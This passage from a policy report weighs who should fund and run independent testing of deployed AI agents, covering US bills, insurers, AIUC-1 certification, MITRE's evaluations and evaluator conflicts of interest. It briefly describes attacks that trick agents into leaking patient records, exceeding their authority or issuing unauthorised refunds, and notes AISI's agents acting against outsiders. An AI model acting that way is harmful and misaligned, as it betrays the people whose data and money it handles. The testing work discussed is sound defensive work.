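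A government that runs the tests itself can use classified information and keep developers' secrets. It also takes responsibility for accidents, as AISI did when its agents acted against outsiders in July 2026.

The main argument for government testing is independence. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a commentary on a proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluations, notes that only about five developers build the most advanced models. It argues that with so few developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing.

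The institute also warns that developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. Testing deployed agents would strain that staff more, because there are many more agents than leading developers.

By contrast, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues that the government should license private verifiers instead of funding CAISI to run the tests, because the tests don't exist yet. That may be true for some catastrophic risks, but the objection is weaker for prompt injection, since testers can already replay attacks from past contests.

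Buying the tests from outside testers is a middle course. In 2024 both NIST and Singapore's media regulator brought in the nonprofit Humane Intelligence to help with their public exercises. A government that buys agent testing chooses the tester itself, so the developer has no contract to offer or withhold. The government can write the minimum number of attempts and the publication date into the contract. It can also hire several firms and assign them at random, as Gujarat's regulator does with pollution auditors.

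The tester still depends on a client, and a government client has political interests. A testing firm that embarrassed an important national company might worry that its contract wouldn't be renewed. Multi-year contracts would help, especially if they ended at different times for different firms.

A government can also pay for things that every tester uses. AISI helped sponsor the prizes in the 2025 competition, and it has released an evaluation tool called the Engineering Playbook. A government could reasonably pay for the imitation workplaces next.

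Paying for a published test environment, such as an imitation clinic, is the safest role for a government whose priorities may change, because other testers could keep using it after the money stopped. Paying for the environment also gives ministers no say in which agents fail the tests.

### What came of the 2024 recommendation

The US government has considered supporting outside testers. In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, published recommendations on holding AI systems to account. One of them, *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), favoured more federal support for independent auditing and red teaming.

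According to NTIA, the government could support testing by helping testers get access to systems, paying for education and research, sponsoring prizes and competitions, or providing data and computing power. NTIA also wanted the government to build its own ability to test, partly as a check on private auditors.

Commenters told NTIA that evaluators, data, computing power and money were all in short supply. Anthropic said that most people skilled in red-teaming worked at private AI labs. Others warned that auditors could end up serving the interests of the companies that hired them.

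Later federal work resembles parts of NTIA's list, though NTIA's advice may not have prompted it. NIST held its public red-teaming pilot that autumn, and CAISI now has a task force to test models. But the pilot ended and the task force is part of the government, so neither gave independent red teamers lasting funding. NTIA had not said how much funding to provide or which kinds of support should come first.

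A bill that members of Congress drafted in June 2026 would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from developers and private verifiers, according to Office of Representative Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. About 12% of the $100 million would cover the worked budget for 30 agents.

Agent testing would have had to compete with CAISI's other work for the $100 million. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the draft would have written CAISI into law, moved it out of NIST and put it in charge of licensing private verifiers and enforcing transparency rules. Authorising the money only permits Congress to spend it, so the funding would still have depended on yearly budgets, as CVE's does.

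The draft also included shared tools. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would have required NIST and the Energy Department to work with federal laboratories and private companies to create testbeds, which are research centres for evaluating the capabilities and weaknesses of AI models. A testbed that included an imitation clinic and was open to outsiders would fit the third role well.

### The framework that the White House kept private

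A government can become more active in testing while telling the public less, as the US did in the summer of 2026. On 2 June, President Trump gave officials 60 days to write a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Participating companies would give the government access to a model up to 30 days before it went on sale.

Officials finished on time and briefed companies on 4 August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the White House, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. The public could not read it. Three people familiar with the discussions had told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

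The White House declined to tell Axios why it won't publicly release its framework for evaluating AI models. The June order classifies the process for measuring models' hacking abilities and does not require officials to publish the rest. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) suggests the motive could be national security or a wish to avoid input from outside researchers.

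National security justifies some secrecy. A list of successful ways to make a model attack a power station would help criminals, and developers could train their models on any test they had seen. Neither danger is a reason to hide which models the framework covers or which "trusted partners" receive early access. Gray Swan keeps its test items secret but still publishes its methods and scores.

Canada's AI safety institute made a similar distinction in advice it published for the international network, arguing that evaluators should state clearly what they tested and how, but withhold sensitive details such as working jailbreaks.

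The secrecy drew criticism from people with different politics. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called it "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute also warned of harm to business in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. Smaller developers had a practical complaint, because companies missing from the briefing might have to decide whether to join without having seen the terms, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

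The programme may also be less voluntary than it sounds. Forlini reports that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by putting export controls on them. It then worked with the company to strengthen their security before letting them return.

If a test finds a dangerous weakness, a government can make the developer fix it, which no charity or industry fund could do. This is an advantage over publishing a bad score and waiting for customers to react. But a clinic choosing between two agents needs to know which attacks the testers tried and which agent resisted them, and a private review, however thorough, doesn't give the clinic that information.

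CAISI's position also changed in the same period. Budd's letter cites a 9 June Wall Street Journal report headlined "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". If CAISI had been running a public testing programme, such a change could have ended publication even with its budget intact. A law or contract that funds agent testing should therefore set the publication dates, so that an official can't withhold a score without openly breaking a rule.

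### Who would pay under the bills in Congress?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ over who would do the testing.

The FRONTIER Act relies on private companies. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July with Representative Lori Trahan, who has since revised it. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have required two kinds of outside examination:

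- **A yearly audit.** Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and had earned more than $50 million, would hire an auditor to check whether they followed their own safety rules.
- **Continuing assessment.** Developers that had spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization". It would report at least every six months, and within seven days of finding that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held.

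The developer could pay its auditor but could not tie the payment to the results. It would presumably pay the verifier too, since it would choose and hire one. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no section that provides public money for testing.

Supporters expect competition to keep verifiers good. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress’s best* argues that developers will avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and that the government can revoke the licences of any that do shoddy work. But developers may also avoid verifiers for being strict, and the threat of losing a licence did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest when factories chose them.

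The July text has some defences against this. Verifiers would have to disclose where their money came from. They would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. The regulator could also order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, much as Gujarat's engineers repeated the auditors' measurements. An extra assessment would work best if the regulator hired and paid a different firm.

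The continuing assessments come closest to testing after release, and developers would have to publish redacted versions of the reports. The public would be unlikely to see the redacted passages, because the bill exempts the government's copies from freedom-of-information requests. The assessments also cover only catastrophic risk, which the bill defines with the same thresholds as the Illinois act, so they too would leave out most attacks on a booking agent.

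The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, also relies on verification organisations. It goes further than FRONTIER by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In his September piece *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

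The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before developers used them internally or released them. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Representative Sara Jacobs, 2026), which does not explain how the government would pay the evaluators. Taxpayers would pay unless the final bill charged developers. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, buyers would see little change before the middle of 2028.

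In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for evaluators inside AI labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. This is a stronger position than his company's lobbying had suggested a month earlier. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

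Evaluators inside a lab could learn things outsiders never will, such as how a model behaves without its safeguards. But they would struggle to test HubSpot's agents, because HubSpot builds them outside the lab with its own tools and permissions. Their findings would also be hard to compare across companies unless every team used the same attacks and published results in the same form.

As their sponsors and Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of these proposals pays for continuous public testing of ordinary agents after release. The White House is not paying for it either. Hashim and colleagues report that its "SI Force" has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, so developers would again hire their own examiners.

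Congress could change this without writing a new bill. The July FRONTIER text already contains a yearly fee for developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, but the fee may cover only the cost of registering them. If ten developers registered and lawmakers widened the fee to include agent testing, each would owe about $1.2 million a year. For a developer that just met the spending threshold, that is less than 0.4% of its average yearly spending on AI. The regulator would then have to pass the money to testers that the developers did not choose, with publication dates fixed in law.

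## Could insurers and the businesses that deploy agents pay?

When a clinic's booking agent leaks patient records, the clinic may have to pay for lawyers, repairs and compensation, and its insurer may have to reimburse it. Neither of them built the agent. Its developer can lose sales because of an accurate test score, but the clinic and insurer can lose money if the score makes the agent look safer than it is.

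But insurers have a limited interest in testing, because they pay only for harm that their policies cover and that somebody claims for. If a stranger reads a patient's records and nobody finds out, the insurer loses nothing. On their own, insurers would probably pay for less testing than patients need.

### How car insurers pay for crash tests

The best precedent is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit that crashes new cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect people. According to IIHS-HLDI's *Who we are*, three associations representing 80% of the US car insurance market founded it in 1959. It first supported other groups' safety work and became a research organisation about ten years later. American and Canadian car insurers still fund it entirely, as IIHS (2025) told Congress.

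More than 100 insurers belong to IIHS-HLDI, and they collect 94% of US premiums for private car liability insurance. Each pays a share of the annual budget in proportion to its premiums, according to IIHS-HLDI's *Membership*. New members pay 20% of their share in the first year and reach the full amount in the fifth.

Suppose insurers split the $12 million annual cost of testing 30 AI agents in proportion to their market share. If every insurer joined, one with 20% of the market would pay $2.4 million a year. If members held only 94% of the market, the same insurer would pay about $2.55 million, so the free riders would cost it roughly $150,000. But if members held only half the market, it would pay $4.8 million and might leave too.

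IIHS usually buys its test cars from dealers, so a carmaker can't send a specially strengthened one. In a test it introduced in 1995, a car travelling at 40 miles an hour hits a barrier with 40% of its front. Sensors in a dummy record the forces on the driver, and engineers measure how far the wreckage has pushed into the cabin. IIHS then gives the car one of four ratings, from good to poor.

IIHS has reported that drivers of cars rated good in this test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. This comparison is observational, and careful people may choose safer cars, but the difference is large. Total road deaths are a worse guide to whether ratings work, because they also depend on speeding, drinking and how far people drive.

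More direct evidence that ratings change car design comes from a crash test that IIHS added in 2012. Only a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits the barrier, and carmakers strengthened their cars to pass. Four years later, IIHS tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned a good rating on the driver's side. Only one protected the passenger equally well. The ratings had worked, but mainly on the side that IIHS tested, so it began rating the passenger's side as well.

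### Would the same arrangement suit AI agents?

Car insurers can learn which cars cost them money because they handle huge numbers of similar claims and a car model's frame may stay the same for years. Claims involving AI agents are newer and more varied, and an agent may change several times before an insurer has settled the first claim.

Agents can also fail all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, and each has a 1% chance a year of making a $100,000 claim. The insurer expects to pay an average of $1 million a year, whether or not the failures are linked. If they are independent, it will almost never pay more than $2.5 million in a year. But if all the clinics use the same agent and a single flaw affects them all, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $100 million, which could bankrupt it. That gives it a strong reason to look for the flaw, or to stop covering agents.

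Car insurers that collect about 85% of premiums also send details of their policies and claims to the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, which publishes losses by make and model. Nobody can do this well for agents until insurers classify failures in the same way. If one insurer records leaks as cyberattacks and another as software errors, their combined figures won't show which agent leaks most.

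The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, has proposed a partial solution. In July 2026 it advised the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, to encourage a common way of classifying AI incidents and near misses. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* suggests recording the cause of each failure, the harm it caused, how long people took to notice it and which suppliers were involved. This would help insurers compare claims, but somebody would still have to collect the information.

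The last condition is that testers can buy the product. For many agents they could open an ordinary account, much as IIHS buys cars from dealers, but other agents are available only under a negotiated contract. Each customer also chooses what its agent may do. A clinic that lets its agent send records outside the clinic has a riskier product than one that doesn't, even if both bought it from the same developer. Testers could score a few typical set-ups, but a clinic with unusual settings would still need its own checks.

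### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurers wrote the wording of most business policies before AI agents existed. If an attacker tricks an agent into emailing records, a policy that covers "unauthorised access" may or may not apply, because the agent had permission to open the records. An insurer might not discover that it covers agents until a client makes a claim.

Some insurers want to remove that uncertainty by excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. *Frontier AI Auditing*, two of whose contributors work at AIUC, urges governments to approve or reject insurers' requests for exclusions quickly. It also recommends that governments require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from leading AI companies.

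Exclusions weaken the case for making insurers pay, because an insurer that has excluded every AI loss gains nothing when agents become safer. A clinic that needs cover then has to find a specialist insurer, which has a reason to test agents but may have too few customers to fund a $12 million programme.

In February 2026 AIUC issued a policy to ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices and voice agents. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers data leaks, as well as financial losses caused by an agent's false statements, and traditional insurers back it. AIUC is still small. Fortune (2025) reported that it had raised $15 million when it launched, from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic.

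### Insurance tied to repeated tests

AIUC's main contribution to testing is AIUC-1, a standard with more than 50 controls for AI agents. A company that wants a certificate has an outside auditor check its policies and safeguards, while AIUC attacks the agent and decides whether to issue it. Schellman, the first auditor AIUC approved, says the testing uses thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents.

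AIUC gives the example of an agent issuing an unauthorised refund. The standard calls for limits on which payment tools the agent can use and how much it can spend, and for a record of each action. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority or open restricted data. A company that pays for the whole cycle gets a test of a finished product with its tools attached, which few public benchmarks provide.

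AIUC repeats its tests every three months between yearly audits. It gave the Financial Stability Board stricter advice, which was to reassess an agent after any important change, such as a new model, a new tool or wider permissions.

The company seeking the certificate is AIUC's customer and presumably pays for the tests. It also chooses its auditor, as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the company decides which of its products, tools and data the certificate covers. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC helps the customer fix gaps before running the tests, so AIUC can judge repairs it helped to plan.

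AIUC publishes the standard, but the public learns much less about the results. Fin, which sells customer-service agents, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certified company receives a detailed report and a badge for its website. Zeltser advises buyers to ask certified companies for evidence from their latest quarterly test. A clinic comparing five agents would have to make five requests and might not be able to compare the answers.

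Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to credit rating agencies being paid by the companies they rate. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified a bad agent.

How convincing that is depends on who pays the claims. Suppose that passing a weak agent brings a certifier $100,000 a year in fees and adds $300,000 a year to expected claims. A certifier that pays all the claims itself would lose $200,000 by passing the agent. But if traditional insurers pay 90% of claims, the certifier pays only $30,000 of the added claims and gains $70,000 overall. The traditional insurers pay the other $270,000, so they should insist on seeing the test results or hire someone else to repeat some of the tests.

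AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest. It also warns that relying on a few testing companies or methods can create "correlated false confidence". If every insurer accepted the same certificate and the tests missed a common flaw, the insurers could all face claims at once.

### What deployers could pay for

Deployers could fund the tests through subscriptions. The programme would need 1,200 subscribers each paying $10,000 a year, which is little for a bank but a lot for a small clinic. Since the scores are public, any subscriber could cancel and read them for free. To keep them, the programme could offer extras, such as a test of their own settings or a vote on which type of agent to test next.

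Early access to scores would be a worse incentive to subscribe. If subscribers saw scores 30 days before everyone else, a clinic without a subscription would often see scores for a version of an agent that had already been replaced.

A buyer can also put testing into its contract with a developer. *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), an opinion article in CyberScoop, recommends a similar approach for ordinary cybersecurity. More than 200 companies had signed a letter endorsing three measures: how much of a system their defences cover, how quickly they contain an attack and whether their fixes work. The letter set no binding targets, so the article urges buyers to enforce the measures through their supplier questionnaires.

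The contract for an agent could require the developer to allow outside testing, announce updates, fix serious weaknesses within 30 days and accept publication of the results. A single clinic would struggle to get these terms from a large developer, but a bank or a hospital chain might succeed.

If every buyer negotiates separately, though, some will pay for tests of the same agent. A thousand buyers spending $20,000 each would pay $20 million for private reports, while the programme would cost $12 million and anyone could read its results. Buyers could at least share an examination of a supplier they all use. The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance also discusses this arrangement, called a pooled audit.

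Governments have more bargaining power because they buy so much. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends making audits part of public purchasing, with especially strong requirements in health and defence. A government could also refuse to buy any agent without a current public score. If public bodies spent a total of $1.2 billion a year on agents, adding a 1% testing charge to their contracts would fund the whole programme. Developers would probably raise their prices to match, so taxpayers would pay much of the cost. Unlike a levy, the charge would not apply to developers that sell nothing to the government.

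### When companies can leave a public test

MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE list, also tests security software, and its experience shows the risk of letting sellers choose whether to take part. Its ATT&CK Evaluations began in 2019. Each year, staff choose real attacker groups, imitate their methods on a simulated network and record what each product detects. MITRE publishes the results without ranking the products.

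Software companies enter voluntarily, and they paid for an earlier round, according to MITRE Engenuity, the branch that ran it. Techzine counted 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks were among the companies absent in 2025.

All three companies said they were leaving to focus on other work. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that Microsoft wanted to concentrate on its own security programme and new products. SentinelOne (2025) cited its product and engineering priorities. Palo Alto Networks said it was moving engineers and testing staff to other work, and in the same statement boasted of perfect detection in the previous two rounds. A company with a perfect record has little to gain from another test and could easily do worse.

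MITRE accepted some of the blame. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) quotes Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, saying that his team makes the test harder each year and that "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". MITRE had also let its yearly planning forum with the companies lapse. A product manager at another software company pointed out that MITRE had begun counting each product's alerts, which exposed products that detected attacks by raising alarms about almost everything.

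Others in the industry thought the test had become a publicity exercise. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which skipped the 2024 round but returned in 2025, called it "vendor theater". An analyst quoted in SecurityWeek gives his criticism some support, warning that a company claiming a score of 100% has probably shown only part of its results, used unrealistic settings or treated the test as a competition.

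MITRE kept the programme going. It set up an advisory council in February 2026, and in May the security company Field Effect announced it would take part in that year's evaluations. But the departures had left room for a competitor. In September the British testing company SE Labs announced PIVOT, a six-month test that also imitates known attackers. According to Poireault's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (2026), the participants include CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

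Palo Alto Networks' return to public testing suggests that it objected to more than the effort MITRE's test required, though it may just have had more staff to spare in 2026. SE Labs plans to publish results in January 2027, after analysts at the research firms Gartner and Forrester have checked them. It ran the pilot privately, which let companies see how they might do before agreeing to a public test.

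A programme for AI agents could lose participants in the same way. If 30 developers each paid $400,000 and only 11 remained, income would fall from $12 million to $4.4 million, which is less than the $7.25 million needed for salaries and containment. Staff who knew this might hesitate to make the test harder, even though attackers were improving.

Testers could avoid most of this problem by buying agents as IIHS buys cars, because a developer couldn't then keep its product out of the results by declining to enter. Large buyers could also discourage developers from leaving. Microsoft could leave MITRE's test because customers kept buying its software without a new result. If a national health service bought only agents with current scores, a developer that left would lose sales.

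### Would insurers and deployers want the results kept private?

Insurers and deployers that pay for tests have a reason to keep the results private. An insurer that alone knew which agents were weak could charge the users of those agents more and everyone else less. Its competitors, unable to tell the agents apart, would attract the riskiest customers. A deployer may prefer secrecy because a bad public score could be used against it in court. For example, if a hospital's agent scores badly and later leaks records, patients can argue that the hospital should have known about the risk.

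The usual reply is that insurers gain when every policyholder's supplier improves. Suppose five insurers each have a fifth of the market, and testing leads to repairs that prevent $30 million in insured losses a year. Each insurer saves $6 million and pays $2.4 million for the testing, so each comes out $3.6 million ahead without needing secret information.

That reply is a good argument for testing but a weaker one for publication, because a developer can repair a flaw after a private report. Insurers benefit from publication only if it does something more, such as steering policyholders towards safer agents or pressing a slow developer to act. IIHS publishes ratings partly for this purpose, and IIHS-HLDI aims to keep using them to influence carmakers under its strategic plan for 2025 to 2029.

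Insurers may not keep the savings, either, because when claims fall, competition pushes premiums down and customers get much of the benefit. But with reliable public scores, insurers might cover agents they would otherwise refuse, and earn premiums from them. Car insurers also compete on price, and they have funded IIHS for more than 60 years.

IIHS publishes its ratings and rewards members with detailed claims data and software that identifies a car's exact model and features. An institute for agents could similarly publish its scores and methods, and give members detailed claims data and help applying the scores to their own policies. It should commit to publication in its charter before the first insurer joins, because members used to private results would have a reason to vote against publishing them.

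## Can testers stay independent of the people who fund them and give them access?

A charter can require an institute to publish its scores, but the testers still choose which attacks to run and how to describe the results. If they find that a clinic's booking agent leaks a patient's record in 3% of attempts, they could write that it resisted 97% of attacks or that it failed about once in every 33. They could give the developer two extra weeks for repairs, or decide that the most damaging scenario was unrealistic and drop it. Any of these choices can be reasonable, so outsiders would struggle to spot a tester who always chose what suited the developer.

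Testers may go easy on a developer without being asked. Their director may know that the largest donor works for the developer and that next year's salaries depend on another gift. The head of the team may want early access to the developer's next agent. An engineer may hope to work there. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR founder Beth Barnes mentioned the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies as one reason METR needed more money to recruit. If an engineer sees a 10% chance of an offer that would pay $400,000 a year more, the expected gain is $40,000 a year, and a harsh report could put it at risk.

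Money, access and job prospects can each compromise testers' independence, and each needs a separate remedy. A government grant would free a testing team's director from relying on a donor, but its engineers might still hope for jobs at the companies they test, and the team would still need early access from those companies.

### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations that want outside evaluations of AI to be rigorous and credible. The non-profit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a 19-page standard with a checklist for evaluators to complete. Its main requirements are:

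1. **Access.** Evaluators can at least send the system open-ended queries, and ideally can examine its internal workings.
2. **Resources.** They have enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to do so thoroughly.
3. **Autonomy.** They decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the findings.
4. **Transparency.** They explain their methods.
5. **Control.** The developer of the system has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
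6. **Policy.** The evaluator publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and follows it.
7. **Disclosure.** The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The checklist asks whether any staff working on it also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

The first three requirements stop a developer from undermining a test and then advertising a good result. Testers could meet the minimum for access by buying ordinary accounts, without any help from the developer.

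AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, which is a weakness for continuous testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out that the standard only works for evaluators who already have enough access to be assessed. A team could meet every requirement in March using free credits, lose the credits in April and be unable to repeat the test in June.

The Forum's members also wrote the rules for judging their own independence. Staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio, all of which evaluate AI, co-wrote *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Professions often write their own codes, and evaluators know where developers put pressure on them, but evaluators have little reason to ban an arrangement they depend on.

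### How three testers handle developers' money

Transluce and METR are both non-profits, and they have drawn the line in different places:

| | Transluce | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Money from AI companies | Allowed, with disclosure; none in 2025 | Has never accepted any |
| Gifts from the companies' employees | Allowed; 38% of revenue in 2025 | Barred for staff of leading AI companies |
| Free use of models | Allowed; disclosed in the research that uses it | Allowed; METR calls the amount "significant" |
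| Staff with conflicts | Must report them; cannot test a developer they work for or have a significant financial interest in | Asks whether full disclosure would make a reasonable person trust the assessment materially less |

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* breaks down the 38% into 32% of 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These donations were unrestricted, so the donors could not tell Transluce what to study. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and, as of November 2026, had carried out no paid evaluations.

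Donors who give unrestricted gifts can still stop giving. If Anthropic's employees all stopped at once, Transluce would lose almost as large a share of its income as the charity behind Let's Encrypt lost in 2023. A 32% loss of income would take $3.84 million from a $12 million testing programme, slightly more than the six-month reserve for salaries and containment.

Transluce deserves credit for publishing figures that its critics can use against it, but it defines "developer employee" narrowly, as someone who worked for a developer at the time of the gift. That would exclude a person who left Anthropic in May with a large shareholding and donated in June, as well as an investor who had never worked there. The share of Transluce's income from people with a stake in AI companies could therefore be higher than 38%.

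According to Barnes's earlier post, METR used to be open to gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. Transluce's 38% would have been under that limit. METR now refuses all such gifts, according to its *Why donate?* page.

A well-known tester can clearly manage without gifts from developers' staff. METR, which refuses them, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which would pay for almost six years of the worked budget. Its supporters include foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute. But METR studies whether people could lose control of advanced AI, and donors who fear that may care much less about a booking agent that leaks appointments. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support for AI assessment "unpredictable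 and insufficient".

Gray Swan has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but its conflicts are harder to manage because the developers it ranks are also its customers. The policy can keep the person who sells to Google away from Google's scores, but every employee's salary still depends partly on developers. Nvidia scored poorly, but that doesn't show how Gray Swan would treat its largest customer.

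### Bak-Coleman's criticism

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (28 November 2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued that the Forum's members are too entangled with the industry to count as independent. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, one METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce and co-founded AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents.

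Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and an oil-funded charity paid the inspectors. The comparison is a fair test of public trust, his main concern. He doesn't identify any evaluation whose result these ties changed, and he says his point is about the structure, not anyone's intentions.

The ties could also bias results in either direction. A donor with Anthropic stock benefits when Anthropic scores well, while one who fears AI may prefer alarming findings. A deployer would therefore have trouble guessing which way to correct a score. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety.

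After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. He replied on 3 December with a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which lists gaps in the standard.

His best point is that the checklist covers only staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a competitor. It leaves out someone who left such a job last month, recently finished a consulting contract or has a job offer. Scientific journals cover a longer period. PNAS, for example, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

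Bak-Coleman found cases of each kind. A METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on a report that assessed OpenAI, and a former OpenAI consultant co-wrote a Transluce report that tested GPT-4o. During METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. Bak-Coleman objects that the checklist could accurately record "No" for simultaneous employment despite those talks.

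The standard does require evaluators to disclose potential conflicts in general, and job talks surely count. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures as his source for them. Transluce also requires staff to report potential conflicts. But a general duty leaves each evaluator to judge what counts as a conflict. The Forum could fix this by adding a specific question about job talks to the checklist.

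Another gap is that AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling its evaluator but lets a rival developer do so if the evaluator discloses the rival's stake. Anthropic invested in the AI research company Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its assessors. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations treat a tie to a competing drug's maker as relevant, so an expert with such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

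The Forum has since taken a stricter position. In a September 2026 letter, published before Bak-Coleman's posts, it said that no leading AI company should own or govern evaluators who work inside AI companies. That would rule out control by a rival but might still allow a small investment like Anthropic's.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Suppose a foundation holds $500 million of shares in a developer and gives a tester $2 million a year. The tester might truthfully report no money from developers or their staff, even though a bad score for the developer could cost the foundation far more than the grant. Transluce's policy leaves the same gap, because it covers gifts from developers and their current employees but not from their investors. A simple fix would be to ask every donor who gives more than $100,000 to declare such holdings.

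Finally, he complains that AEF-1 cannot deal with a developer's power over future access. Disclosure works badly here because an evaluator who hopes for an invitation next year may have no contract, gift or shareholding to disclose.

### Access is a form of payment

A developer that gives a tester free credits to run its agents is covering part of the tester's costs, but percentages of revenue leave this out. Suppose a tester raises $5 million in cash from foundations and uses $5 million worth of free credits from developers. It could report that none of its revenue came from developers, although they supplied half of its resources. Transluce discloses credits in the research that uses them, but its yearly percentages cover only money. Testers should publish the total credits they use from each developer every year, valued at the price an ordinary customer would pay.

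Barnes listed free model access among the reasons METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She noted that several companies provided this access even when METR wasn't evaluating their models.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* offers some evidence of how this dependence affects testers, drawn from twelve African evaluation projects. It looks at who designed each project and who controlled the computers, funding and model access. It counts a grant as the evaluator's own while it lasts, but a provider's credits as only partly the evaluator's, because the provider can withdraw them. None of the projects that designed their own tests but didn't control their resources achieved more than partial independence.

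That result follows partly from the definitions, since independence includes being able to continue without a provider's approval. It doesn't show that anyone softened a finding, but it does describe a testing programme that writes its own attacks and runs them all on free credits.

### Terms of service and safe harbours

A carmaker can't stop the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety from buying one of its cars and crashing it. An AI developer has more power over testers, because its terms of service may forbid customers from attacking the agent. Making 20,000 hostile runs a month against one agent will also resemble a criminal attack, so the developer's security software could suspend the testing programme's accounts even if nobody at the company objected to the tests.

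In an open letter in March 2024, researchers asked AI companies to change this. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reports their complaint that developers' terms were curbing independent safety research. More than 150 people had signed by the time Mearian covered the letter, which went to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories asked for a safe harbour, with legal and technical protections for good-faith research.

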